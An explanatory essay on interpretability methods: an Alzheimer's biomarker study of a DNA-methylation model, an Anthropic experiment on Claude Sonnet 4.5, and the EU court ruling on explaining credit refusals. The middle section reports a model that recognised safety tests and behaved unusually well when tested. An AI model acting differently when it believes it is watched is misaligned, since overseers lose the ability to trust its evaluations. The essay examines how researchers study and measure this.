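### Fragment length in a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire used learned features, probes and a PCA map together to study Pleiades, a medical model with 7 billion parameters built by Prima Mente. Pleiades processes fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood and their methylation, which consists of small chemical tags on the DNA. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using samples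 from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire wanted to know what the classifier relied on.

Probes showed that Pleiades' last layer accurately encoded the methylation and length of each fragment, but held less information about where in the genome it came from. Probes can't show whether the classifier used this information. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradient attribution to estimate how much each learned feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had pointed to methylation.

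They next built a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression, from measurements that people can understand. They calculated seven statistics of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that proved useful most consistently in resampled training data. They chose some of the length ranges from a PCA map of the activations, on which fragments formed a U-shaped curve ordered by length. They built comparable classifiers from other measurements and tested them all on 25 people from a separate study:

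| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies entirely above 0.5, the score for guessing, which is some evidence that length helps detect the disease in new people. The 25 people differed from the training group in age and method of diagnosis, so the signal is less likely to have come only from a quirk of the first study. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on data about Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

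The evidence that fragment length works better than methylation is weaker. With only 25 people, the intervals are wide and overlap over much of their range. Goodfire also acknowledges that length may be associated with some other difference between patients and healthy participants, and that only laboratory work could establish a biological cause.

The simple classifier also does not prove that Pleiades' diagnosis depends on length, because a measurement can predict a disease even if a particular model ignores it. The evidence about the model comes from the gradient scores, which estimate the effect of removing a learned feature. Goodfire does not report removing the nine features and rerunning the diagnosis. The case for length would be considerably stronger if removing them made the diagnosis much worse and removing nine other equally active features did not.

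Learned features probably had an advantage over input scores here. The model's inputs are individual DNA letters and methylation marks, but length is a property of the whole fragment, so a SHAP score for each letter could not show that length mattered. However, cancer researchers already use fragment length, so a scientist could have tested it without examining the model's internals. Goodfire makes the more modest claim that the analysis helped to choose which of many possible hypotheses to test first, and the results support that.

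The account comes from Goodfire and promotes the company's own tools. Goodfire says validation in larger groups of patients is underway but gives no results from it.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Researchers can measure fragment length without the model, but whether a model has recognised that it is in a test concerns its internal state. Anthropic faced this question in 2025 with its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised safety tests as tests. It tended to behave unusually well when it did, so its good results might not carry over to real use.

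Scores for the words in a test could show which details influenced the model's answer, but not whether they did so by making the model treat the situation as artificial. Reading the model's written reasoning would help only when the model mentioned suspecting that the situation was artificial.

Anthropic's researchers compared learned features at different stages of training and reported the results in the system card, the safety report that accompanied the model. Some of the features that had grown stronger on the test scenarios related to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind during the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. They treated this as evidence that recognising the tests had contributed to its good behaviour.

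This is stronger evidence of a causal role than the gradient scores in the Alzheimer's study, because the researchers changed the activations and observed what the model did. But the suppression may have had other effects. A feature for suspicious content may also help the model recognise real fraud, and interfering with any large set of activations can make a model behave worse. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with the effect of suppressing unrelated features by the same amount. Even a clear difference would show only that these features influence behaviour in the tests, which may not represent every real situation.

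### What a company owes a person it refuses

A person who is refused credit wants to understand the decision well enough to challenge it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her some help by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in February 2025, in *Case C-203/22* (2025), known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A telephone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

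One company calculated the score and another refused the contract, but this split did not matter. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court had decided in the earlier SCHUFA case that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes a duty to explain the procedure and principles instead of disclosing the algorithm. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret,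 it must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. The judgment does not prescribe SHAP or any other technique.

The small loan model shows why counterfactuals suit this purpose. The bank could tell an applicant with a steady income but no clean repayment record, "With a clean record, you would have been approved." The bank can verify this statement by running the model once more, and it is true of both networks A and B. It also helps the applicant, who can now check her repayment record for mistakes.

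Input scores would be less clear, especially for an applicant who meets neither condition. If the baseline is the average of the four kinds of applicant, SHAP gives each of her two entries a score of −1/8. These scores show that both entries count against her, but not that changing only one would leave the decision unchanged. She could learn that from a counterfactual that changes both entries and a statement that neither change is enough alone.

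Scores might still form part of an adequate explanation if the bank puts them into plain language and says what it is comparing her with. The Court requires a description of what the company *actually* applied, which is a reason to avoid conditional SHAP here, since it can assign importance to an input feature that the model never uses. Default TreeSHAP is also risky because the main reason in its output may depend on how the software arranged the tree.

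Lawyers do not seem to consider any one of the usual kinds of explanation sufficient on its own. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked nine legal experts to assess explanations of refused loans, then interviewed six legal professionals. Each expert saw a SHAP plot of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP plot, a table of counterfactuals, or a pair of rules.

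The experts found the overall SHAP plot unclear and unsuitable for contesting a decision. They were evenly divided on whether a customer could use the individual SHAP plots to contest the refusal. A small majority thought a customer could use the counterfactuals to do so, but most considered the counterfactuals unclear to an average customer. They also thought neither the individual SHAP plots nor the counterfactuals would let a customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair.

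Only six experts judged the counterfactuals and eight judged the individual SHAP plots, so the small differences between the methods could easily be due to chance. The doubts about fairness are easier to trust because they follow from what the explanations contain. A customer who reads "You would have been approved with a higher income" cannot learn from it how the bank treats other people with the same income. One expert thought the counterfactuals would please customers who wanted to improve their chances, but saw no way to use them to assess discrimination.

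An explanation based on learned features would probably not satisfy the Court's requirement by itself. When network A refuses an applicant, it is true that hidden unit h was inactive, but she can neither understand that statement nor check it against her records. The company would have to trace even a well-labelled feature, such as one for unstable earnings, back to the personal data that activated it. It would also have to test the label, because it would be giving the label as a reason it had actually applied.

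Internal evidence could be more useful to an authority or a court that doubts the bank's explanation. If the bank denies that its model infers applicants' ethnic origin from their addresses, a probe could show that the activations contain this information, and removing it could show whether the decisions depend on it. But an inspector should also change the addresses and compare the decisions. This directly tests how the bank treats people and requires no access to the network's internals.
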